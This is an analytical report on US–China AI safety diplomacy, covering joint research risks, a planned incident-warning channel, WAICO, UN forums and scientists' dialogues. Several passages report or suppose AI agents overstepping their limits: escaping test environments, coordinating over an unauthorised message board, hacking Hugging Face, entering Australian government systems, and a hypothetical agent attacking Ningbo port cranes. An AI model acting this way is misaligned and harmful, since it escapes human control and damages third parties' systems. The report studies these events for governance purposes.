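Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of joint safety research. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets about something other than AI, or let a dishonest partner plant a hidden flaw. Some safety techniques do improve performance, such as training on human ratings, which made chatbots both less harmful and more useful. The researchers judge work on verification and shared protocols to be less risky than work on evaluations and shared infrastructure.

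This ranking is based on argument rather than a count of actual leaks. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety and so has an interest in cooperation. Even so, the paper is more useful than a general claim that talks are safe or dangerous, because the risk depends on what people exchange.

An incident notice could reveal very little. One government might tell the other when an AI agent escaped from a test, what kind of system it was attacking, and how to block it. The recipient would learn that its rival had suffered a failure, and perhaps that the rival had a model capable of such an attack, but not how to build that model. The main danger is that the notice exposes a weakness before anyone has fixed it, so the sender might leave out technical details that the recipient doesn't need for its own defence.

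Bucknall and colleagues see a common definition of an AI incident as a sensible early step. Agreeing on one would not require either government to reveal secrets, since it mostly means writing down what both already know. They would still have to decide how serious an incident must be before they report it and who receives the notice, but they could do all this without mentioning any real model.

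**Evaluation methods** are more sensitive. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers try to draw out its best performance, and the techniques they use may also make it more capable in ordinary use. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" helped testers, but it also improved results on many tasks, and developers built it into their products. A malicious developer could use a detailed test for biological weapons skills as a training target, and a test against a country's real computer networks could reveal how those networks work.

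Other work on evaluation carries little risk. The two sides could compare ways to detect whether a model has already seen the test questions, or test how often models produce false information. They could also use public testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, which Chinese researchers can download without a meeting.

Joint tests of a closed American model raise the problem of distillation because the testers need the model's answers. Asking 10,000 questions ten times each would produce 100,000 exchanges, or about 0.6% of the number Anthropic alleged. But even a small set can be valuable. *s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) reports a large improvement in a model's mathematical reasoning after training on 1,000 carefully chosen questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. It would be safer for the model's owner to run the test and return only the scores,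 but the other side would then need a way to check that the scores were genuine.

Verification methods address that kind of doubt by letting one party check a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, without learning everything else about the system. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed surveillance flights over their territory but agreed in advance how sharp the cameras could be. Research on these methods need not reveal anything about a particular model, but using them might, because inspectors in a data centre could see what hardware it has and how its owners protect it.

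A dishonest partner might also help to design a verification tool with a secret flaw and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders who find mistakes. Later in 2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues published *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six largely separate ways to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. With several methods in use, a cheat would have to defeat more than one, but much of the technology still needs to be built and tested.

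Sharing model internals would reveal the most. A rival with the weights could remove the model's safeguards, and detailed training methods could help it build the next model. Governments can send warnings or agree on a test without exchanging weights or training methods. Even for securing weights, Bucknall and colleagues propose sharing the standards for protection while each company keeps its actual defences secret.

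British and American evaluators can test open-weight Chinese models such as Kimi K3 themselves, whether or not China attends a summit. But they can't learn from the weights how Moonshot trained the model, which dangerous abilities it looked for before release, or what it would do if it found one. Moonshot could answer the last two questions in a meeting without revealing much that would help a competitor.

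## The direct US–China channel

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them at a meeting near San Francisco. Both sides sent officials well below ministerial rank. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, a State Department envoy, led the Americans. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation that also included people from the science and industry ministries, the Cyberspace Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission. It therefore represented most of the bodies that run Chinese AI policy.

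The Geneva talks produced no joint statement. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and China said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments discussed a second round but do not appear to have held one before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi made more progress in their own meeting in Lima in November 2024, where they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The two leaders did not say how either country would show that it was complying, and Biden had only two months left as president.

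### Beijing and New York: which dialogue was the first?

Donald Trump raised AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. On the flight home he told reporters that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, he replied "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The two presidents signed nothing on the subject, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that China then announced an AI dialogue but the United States issued no similar statement. In July, Chow reported that the governments had still given few details.

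Each side attributed the talks to its own strength in the technology. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in May that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were leading the technology race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

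Fear of cyberattacks is a more convincing motive for both governments. Concern rose in Washington and Beijing after Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* argued that Beijing worried that American firms would develop powerful cyber tools and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese networks exposed. China therefore had its own reason to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication.

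The next talks took place in New York on September 20. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations with the United States, met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in its headline but covers only trade until its last sentence. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to set up a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI incidents, and that he hoped they could reach a common understanding of the main risks, such as runaway agents and non-state actors. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong report on the interview, adds that he expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen about two months later.

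On September 24 He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, said the New York talks had included the first dialogue on AI "under the China–US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (translated from 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese news site's copy of a state television report). Roytburg and others reported this as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, which would leave out Geneva. The ministry's wording is accurate because the foreign ministry handled the Geneva talks. It also shows that economic and trade officials were now in charge of the subject.

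### Washington: one dialogue with two names

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25. The White House published a fact sheet on the results that night, and China published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House called the new forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said it would cover AI's risks as well as its benefits. The rest of the wording is nearly identical, which suggests officials negotiated it together.

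The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China doesn't seem to have treated this as binding, since Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published the same Saturday, uses only the older term. The difference is probably harmless as long as the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. But elsewhere the word means AI far beyond human ability, and if negotiators wrote that meaning into the rules for the incident channel, the rules would not cover the agents that already cause trouble.

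The two texts also differ on timing. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". Both wrote of a "next" exchange, so they apparently counted New York as the first.

The presidents' positions differed more than those of their officials. On September 24 Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that this was "China's position also", and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later Xi, standing next to him, said that AI must always remain under human control.

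### Did the dialogue meet in November?

There is no public record of a separate session in November. He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer spoke by video on November 6, but Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) describes a call about trade and doesn't mention AI. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the governments had not announced a date. By December 5, neither government had published a list of delegates or any results.

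The two governments may have counted the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 as the exchange. Bessent had said on November 10 that this meeting would advance the dialogue, and he travelled to China for it. Bessent and He Lifeng could also have held a quiet session on AI that week. Bessent had told an audience in New York that he expected an exchange of best practices on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command of the technology. If officials did meet, there is no public sign that they discussed either subject. EconoTimes noted that China's summary of the plans had listed neither.

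After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but admitted they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent is the source for the reported agreement on military AI. On November 20 he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, Lawder and Chiacu reported, he said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. Requiring human involvement in any military decision would prevent a drone from choosing its own target, whereas requiring it only for the launch of a major operation would allow this if a general had ordered the attack.

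In Shenzhen, Xi called for human control of AI, but in general terms. Eight days after Bessent's interview, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The Lima statement covers only nuclear weapons, but it is firmer than the pledge because both governments published it.

### The incident channel, step by step

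Bessent has described the channel as a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. Notification requires someone to notice the incident, decide that it qualifies, and send a message to a person who knows how to handle it. Officials have said very little publicly about most of these steps.

| Step | Public | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what counts | "Serious" incidents; the US proposed those related to national security | The threshold; whether near misses count |
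| Detecting it | Nothing | Whether companies must tell their government, and how fast |
| Sending the warning | The government whose models are involved | Which office, and who has to approve |
| Receiving it | The other government | Which office, and whether anyone is there at night |
| Contents | Nothing | How much technical detail, and in which language |
| Response | Nothing | Whether to reply, keep the warning secret or hold off from retaliating |

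The morning after the White House announcement, Berkowitz (2026) raised the problems of threshold and content in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes found that both were still unresolved. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who had argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

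Whether an event counts as an incident depends on where the threshold is set. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed. This was clearly an incident if the term covers a model entering a foreign government's computers without permission, but not if it requires serious harm.

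A low threshold for warnings seems better for the first few years. Reporting small failures would be embarrassing, but it would give both governments practice, and a message would look less alarming if it were the tenth that year. But each message also admits a weakness, and an American administration that has accused Chinese companies of theft will not want to do that every month. As a compromise, the governments could exchange brief notices of minor cases twice a year and keep the urgent line for agents that have reached the other country.

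### An agent escapes

Suppose an American laboratory is testing an agent's hacking skills on a Friday evening in California, which is Saturday morning in China. The agent finds a flaw in the test environment, gets onto the internet and takes over a rented server. It uses the server to break into the computers that schedule the cranes at the port of Ningbo, but nothing has broken yet.

Two hours later, engineers at the laboratory notice the strange traffic and stop the agent, though they can't rule out that it left a copy running. Their logs contain several hundred addresses, one of them in Ningbo. They have to tell their government, but the company's lawyers may want to wait. Bessent has said that OpenAI's management was responsible when the company's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. A company that expects to be blamed has a reason to investigate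 before reporting, so the channel needs a domestic rule that requires companies to report within hours.

It is also unclear whom the company should call. The Treasury leads the dialogue, but a laboratory would be more likely to know people at the FBI or the Commerce Department's AI testing institute. Somebody there must then decide whether the incident is serious. Because the cranes are still moving, an official who waits for damage may decide not to send anything.

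A useful first message could be short. It would give the time of the escape, the addresses and accounts the agent used, the systems it may have reached, ways to recognise and block the agent, and whether the laboratory has stopped it. It would also state that no American agency ordered the intrusion and name someone to call back.

In Ningbo, meanwhile, technicians have found a very fast intruder coming from an American address. Chinese security officials already accuse the National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps their country's time, and they could easily take this for another such operation. A warning gives them a second explanation and a way to test it. If the laboratory says it stopped the agent at 12:05 and the intruder in Ningbo stopped at the same time, that explanation becomes more believable. It still isn't proof, because an intelligence agency could stage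 both events, and an escaped AI would be a convenient cover story. Beijing would probably ask for the laboratory's logs, and the channel has no public rule on whether Washington should provide them.

The warning also has to reach the port. If it arrives at He Lifeng's office on a Saturday, his staff must find someone at the Cyberspace Administration or the police, who must then find someone in Ningbo. An agent could do most of its damage in that time. The channel would be more useful for stopping Beijing from treating an accident as an attack than for protecting the cranes. Direct contact between the two countries' cybersecurity response teams would be faster, so the governments could send the technical details that way and the political message through the channel.

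The case is harder when the model is Chinese and open-weight. If a criminal in a third country ran an agent on Moonshot's Kimi and it attacked an American hospital, Bessent's description would make Beijing responsible for the warning because the model is Chinese. But neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government could have seen the agent running. A duty to warn would work better if it fell on the country where someone operates the system, which for a closed model is usually the developer's country.

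### Why a treasury secretary and a vice premier?

He Lifeng and Bessent have much more authority than the officials who met in Geneva, and they meet often. The New York meeting was the eighth round of trade consultations between their teams, so the two governments could add AI to the agenda without either having to create a separate series of talks and risk looking eager.

In May Bessent said the Treasury had been working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed weaknesses in their software, in preparation for models like Mythos. An AI agent that attacked payment systems would harm banks in both countries, so this may be the easiest risk for two economic officials to discuss.

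However, neither official runs the institutions that would have to act. The Treasury does not test AI models. In China, Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who attended the Paris summit, supervised industry and information technology at the time. Neither He nor Bessent commands armed forces, though the most striking result Bessent has claimed for the talks concerns military decisions. The two countries agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so defence officials may end up handling those questions.

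The bigger danger is that AI gets lost among the trade issues or becomes a bargaining chip. AI received one sentence in the Xinhua report from New York and none in the report on the November call, in which the Chinese side complained about new American trade restrictions. The trade truce expires in January 2027. If the truce collapsed, Bessent and He might stop meeting, and the AI dialogue would then stop too. China suspended a cyber working group in 2014 after the United States indicted Chinese officers, although both sides presumably still found the group useful.

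The governments could avoid this by leaving He and Bessent in charge and giving the technical work to a smaller group with its own meeting schedule. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold them back. Such exchanges don't require a treasury secretary to be present and could continue during a tariff dispute.

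### Two powers and everyone else

Washington opposes widening its talks with China. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*), but it still describes the UN as the main place to govern the technology.

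Other governments appear to have said little in public about the channel. After the Beijing summit, CFR described a worry that the two powers would make deals without consulting other countries. Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September that the top priority was to "retain human judgment and control" over AI, which is close to what Xi said in Washington the next day. The minister also objected to safety measures that deny technology to poorer countries. A government with that concern might fear an agreement between the two states that make most of the technology, because it would have no say in the terms.

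The channel can hardly be the reason the United States avoids wider commitments, because Washington refused the Paris statement in February 2025 and voted against the UN resolution on military AI that October, long before Bessent and He discussed AI in New York. The dialogue could still make such refusals easier to defend, because an American official can now tell critics that Washington is already talking to the only other country that matters. That would be a loss for countries like Australia. An American model entered Australia's Medicare statistics service, and a warning line between Washington and Beijing would not have alerted Canberra.

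The United States and China could also publish a shared definition of an AI incident and a form for the warning message, which other governments could adopt without joining a negotiation. Nearly 200 countries would need years to agree on a definition, and it would mean little if the United States and China stayed out. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for a global alert system that would follow smaller agreements and ways of verifying them, and a working form would be a start. Other governments would benefit only if the definition were public, and neither Washington nor Beijing has said that it plans to publish one.

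Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. By early December neither government had announced plans for AI there, and the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce were also left for that meeting. The United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The two presidents may therefore discuss the incident channel in Miami while the other leaders have no session on the subject, although an escaped AI agent could reach their countries just as easily.

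## China's own forums and Western absence

While Washington and Beijing set up their own channel, Chinese officials kept telling other countries that the United Nations should be the main place to govern AI and that every state should have an equal voice there. Xi Jinping set out this position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 18, 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls and two weeks before Bletchley. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two of the initiative's principles, respect for each nation's sovereignty over how it uses AI and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN.

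The Initiative also covered safety, with Xi calling for tests matched to a system's level of risk and for AI to stay under human control. In July 2025 the Chinese government added a Global AI Governance Action Plan, with one of its 13 points on safety. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the plan came out three days after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan again treated the UN as the main forum.

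By 2026 Chinese diplomats were emphasizing the freedom to choose a supplier more. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, defined digital sovereignty that July as a country's right to choose AI products without having to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). This definition suits China, whose companies give their models away and whose main rival restricts exports. But it has little to do with safety, since a government could freely choose a product without ever testing it.

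China has practical reasons to prefer the UN. Developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, and no host can exclude China. CSIS argues that Beijing wants to weaken American leadership and gain goodwill while Washington withdraws. Such motives don't make China's position wrong, and many countries that Western hosts never invited share it. But China's preference for the UN is somewhat at odds with its decision to found WAICO, its own AI organisation outside the UN.

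### What 29 states signed in Shanghai

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has examined WAICO's founding agreement article by article. The agreement sets four aims: to make AI available to all, to expand cooperation on fair terms, to narrow the gap in access, and to address AI's risks together while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. The organisation covers only civilian uses. Its functions include training, joint research, support for open-source work, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards. Members also commit to promoting "convergence" with the UN's work, which is how China reconciles WAICO with its preference for the UN.

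WAICO has two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a vote of two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and 14 votes are enough if only 20 members attend and nobody abstains. (Magliveras gives 13, which is less than two-thirds.) No member has a veto, so under the rules the others could outvote China.

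The WAICO agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that two states could then make up a quorum, which would turn the organization into a bilateral arrangement. A more likely problem is that a few early members, presumably including China, would write the rules of procedure and financial regulations for states that ratify later.

Members will pay annual contributions on the Universal Postal Union's scale, which has ten classes and an extra one for the poorest countries. WAICO may also earn money from projects and accept donations from governments, companies and individuals, provided the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's aims. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund it. Members must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

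SESEC lists the founding members by region:

| Region | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Asia (13, counting Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Africa (10) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Latin America (4) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
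| Europe (2) | Belarus, Serbia |

Eight more states signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and embassies in Beijing signed for the other six, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

The United States did not sign, and neither did any other G7 country or any member of the European Union. South Korea, Singapore and India did not sign either. India had hosted the previous AI summit and belongs with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies. China is the only signatory with a company at the frontier of AI.

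At a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, Western experts called WAICO an "optics exercise" with few high-level signatories, few African participants and no clear commitments. They were wrong about Africa, since more than a third of the founders were African. Their criticism of the signatories' rank was also too harsh, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among those who signed. But their criticism about commitments was reasonable, because none of the functions that Magliveras lists requires a member to test a model, set a risk threshold or report an incident.

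### Xi in Shanghai, an ambassador in Geneva

Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in person on July 17, the day after the signing. He had sent a vice minister to Bletchley, a vice premier to Paris and a vice minister to New Delhi. Leaders usually appear at summits they host, as Rishi Sunak, Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi all did, so it is fairer to compare Xi's appearance with the same conference a year earlier, when Premier Li Qiang gave the opening speech. By that measure, China had raised the rank of its opening speaker.

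Xi promised that over five years China would provide developing countries with 5,000 training places, set up centres for AI applications with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and promote its "Mazu" weather-warning system in 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). He also promised laws and standards to keep AI safe and controllable, but these were domestic commitments.

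Western attendance is harder to establish. Magliveras counted representatives from more than 100 countries, so some Western diplomats probably attended. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) names UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, as guests, but no Western minister or chief executive. The foreign ministry's account of the signing doesn't name one either. Chinese officials would have had good reason to publicize such a visitor, so probably no Western government sent anyone very senior. In 2025, Macron's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, spoke at the conference, and Tesla, Alphabet and Amazon took part.

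Western absence from WAICO differs from China's absence from the second day at Bletchley because any state may apply to join, subject to the Council's approval. Western governments have chosen not to. They have some reason for caution, since members would help align technical standards in an organisation that China designed and hosts. SESEC leaves open whether this will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. The Council can also grant observer status, which would let a European government find out without joining.

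The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance had opened in Geneva eleven days before Xi's speech. Ambassador Jia spoke for China. The American speaker, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, talked about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Roberto Viola, the civil servant who runs the European Commission's digital department, spoke for the EU and warned against a race to the bottom. None of the three sent a minister. Washington's attendance was still a step up from September 2025, when it skipped the dialogue's launch in New York.

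China put more effort into the AI for Good summit, a technology fair and conference that opened in the same Geneva hall when the dialogue ended. Capelouto saw Chinese officials and executives there recommending open models to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere, beneath a banner for the "Group of Friends of Global Governance". The heads of the leading American laboratories stayed away, although Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented.

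### The UN's scientific panel

The dialogue relies on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for evidence. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates through an independent review, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecoms agency. The General Assembly created both the dialogue and the panel by consensus in August 2025, but in February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members.

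In its preliminary report, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI can do, and that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. That probably protects the panel, but it leaves the recommendations to a dialogue among 193 governments.

Those governments have made little progress. The dialogue's two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. Child protection stood out among its themes, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. In the center's view, including everyone gives the dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The next session is on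 May 3–4, 2027, and the dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

### The American case against global governance

The Trump administration has stated its reasons openly. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized many international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and said the Chinese Communist Party had growing influence over them. The plan called for countering that influence. Kratsios told the UN Security Council that September that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to CSIS, he dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation".

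The administration wants other countries to follow American standards by buying American technology. Kratsios offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure. At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on a pro-growth approach to AI. Trump told the General Assembly on September 22 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", he added, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

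The worry about Chinese influence has some basis. Capelouto reports that Chinese companies have helped to shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance that many developing countries adopted. China also led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving. But this seems a better argument for sending a strong delegation than for staying away. The United States used to take that view. Under Trump, it endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped to found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020.

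The fear of regulation is harder to reconcile with the UN's current initiatives, which, according to Magliveras, cannot produce binding law. He adds that nobody there is discussing a treaty. An American official could reasonably object to a treaty before talks on one begin, but that argument is weak against a shared form for reporting incidents, which Washington has been willing to discuss with Beijing alone.

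### The executives at the Security Council

The day after Trump's speech, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a briefing on frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Members could also consider the UN scientific panel's new account of how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face.

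Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all asked governments for incident reporting. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for passing on warnings. According to Roytburg, he also said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Amodei called for common tests, a ban on AI-made biological weapons, verification and an alert system.

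Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, proposed requiring companies to share full agent traces, the complete records of what an agent did, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also told the Council that his team had tried to fight off the July attack with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. This is one episode, and Delangue's business depends on open models, but it was a better argument for open source than anything reported from the Chinese ambassador.

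That ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke for China, as Xi was arriving near Washington for his state visit. Fu warned against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and against unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony". Kratsios said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development. His wording was more measured than in his remark about fixations a year earlier, but his conclusion was the same. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to pursue a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. In ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), neither Fu nor Kratsios took up the executives' request for common tests.

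Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can bind every UN member. However, the United States and China both have a veto, so the Council could pass a binding measure on AI only if neither country opposed it.

### Do parallel forums help or hurt safety?

One fear is that governments now pick the forum with the fewest requirements. A country that wants cheap models and training can join WAICO, one that wants chips can sign up to Pax Silica, and neither has to address safety. A more hopeful view is that the newer forums bring in states that Western hosts left out. The table lists what each forum has produced on safety.

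| Forum | Safety content | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Seoul Summit, ministers' statement, 2024 | A plan for thresholds of severe risk | China attended but did not endorse it |
| G7 in Évian, June 2026 | A declaration on protecting children; leaders also discussed sharing incidents | China |
| Pax Silica statement on AI, June 2026 | A pro-growth approach | China |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Two of four themes, on safe AI and on human oversight; no commitments | Nobody, but the big powers sent no ministers |
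| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | One of four aims; no tests, thresholds or incident reports | The G7, the EU and India |
| Security Council briefing, September 2026 | Detailed proposals from the invited speakers, which the Council did not adopt | Most states, since only 15 have seats |

A country can easily join both sides, as Kazakhstan did when it joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Neither text required it to do much about dangerous models. The split between forums can't be the main reason for such weak commitments, because the Paris and New Delhi texts also contained little on safety, and China and the United States both attended those summits. The Seoul ministerial statement was more specific, but China did not endorse it. Broader participation seems to weaken a text, and the Center on International Cooperation makes roughly the same point about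 the UN.

Demand for safety measures is also low among governments. In the consultations before Geneva they ranked capacity-building first, so WAICO, which offers training and models, is giving them what they asked for. It would probably have much the same aims even if the West had joined.

The hopeful view of WAICO is right about membership. Of its 29 founders, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which began the summit series, and none of the eight later signatories had. The other 33 countries already had a seat at the UN dialogue, however, so WAICO adds a permanent staff and a budget rather than a first invitation to international AI talks.

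If its members wanted to work on safety, the Council could set up a working group on incidents without changing the agreement, because it can already create subsidiary bodies. Some of Xi's 5,000 trainees could also learn to test models, which would help countries whose ministries will run open Chinese systems and have nobody to check them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has already invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. It made the invitation at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, where Western companies were present.

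Costa Rica has proposed connecting the separate forums through an agreement by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). WAICO's members could adopt these without joining a Western group, and European governments could adopt them without joining WAICO. Chatham House says this could not restrain the United States or China. It would at least help regulators in different countries, such as Kenya and France, recognise when they were dealing with the same fault in the same model.

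## Scientists, safety institutes and unofficial talks

In March 2024, two months before the American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI, scientists from both countries met in Beijing and agreed on a list of things no AI system should do. Nobody there could make a company or a ministry obey it. Unofficial talks let people try out wording, learn what the other side would reject, and get to know experts who may later advise their governments.

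### From guest list to statement

The Beijing meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings with local partners and, according to IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

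The organisers of unofficial talks choose the guests, though governments can still interfere. For example, Chinese professors generally need their university's permission to travel abroad. Confidentiality rules let participants suggest an idea without having to defend it in public. IDAIS publishes its statements and the names of those who sign, but not who argued for what, so outsiders can't tell which points a Chinese or American scientist refused to accept.

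In Venice, the scientists spent the first day discussing topics such as verification and warning thresholds, and turned the results into a statement that they presented to a group of policymakers the next day. In Beijing, they presented their list to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), from FAR.AI, the research group that sponsored the Safe AI Forum at the time. That account does not name the officials or mention any promise from them.

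### Five dialogues and their red lines

| Dialogue | Some Chinese signatories | Some other signatories | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi | Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark | A third of AI research spending for safety |
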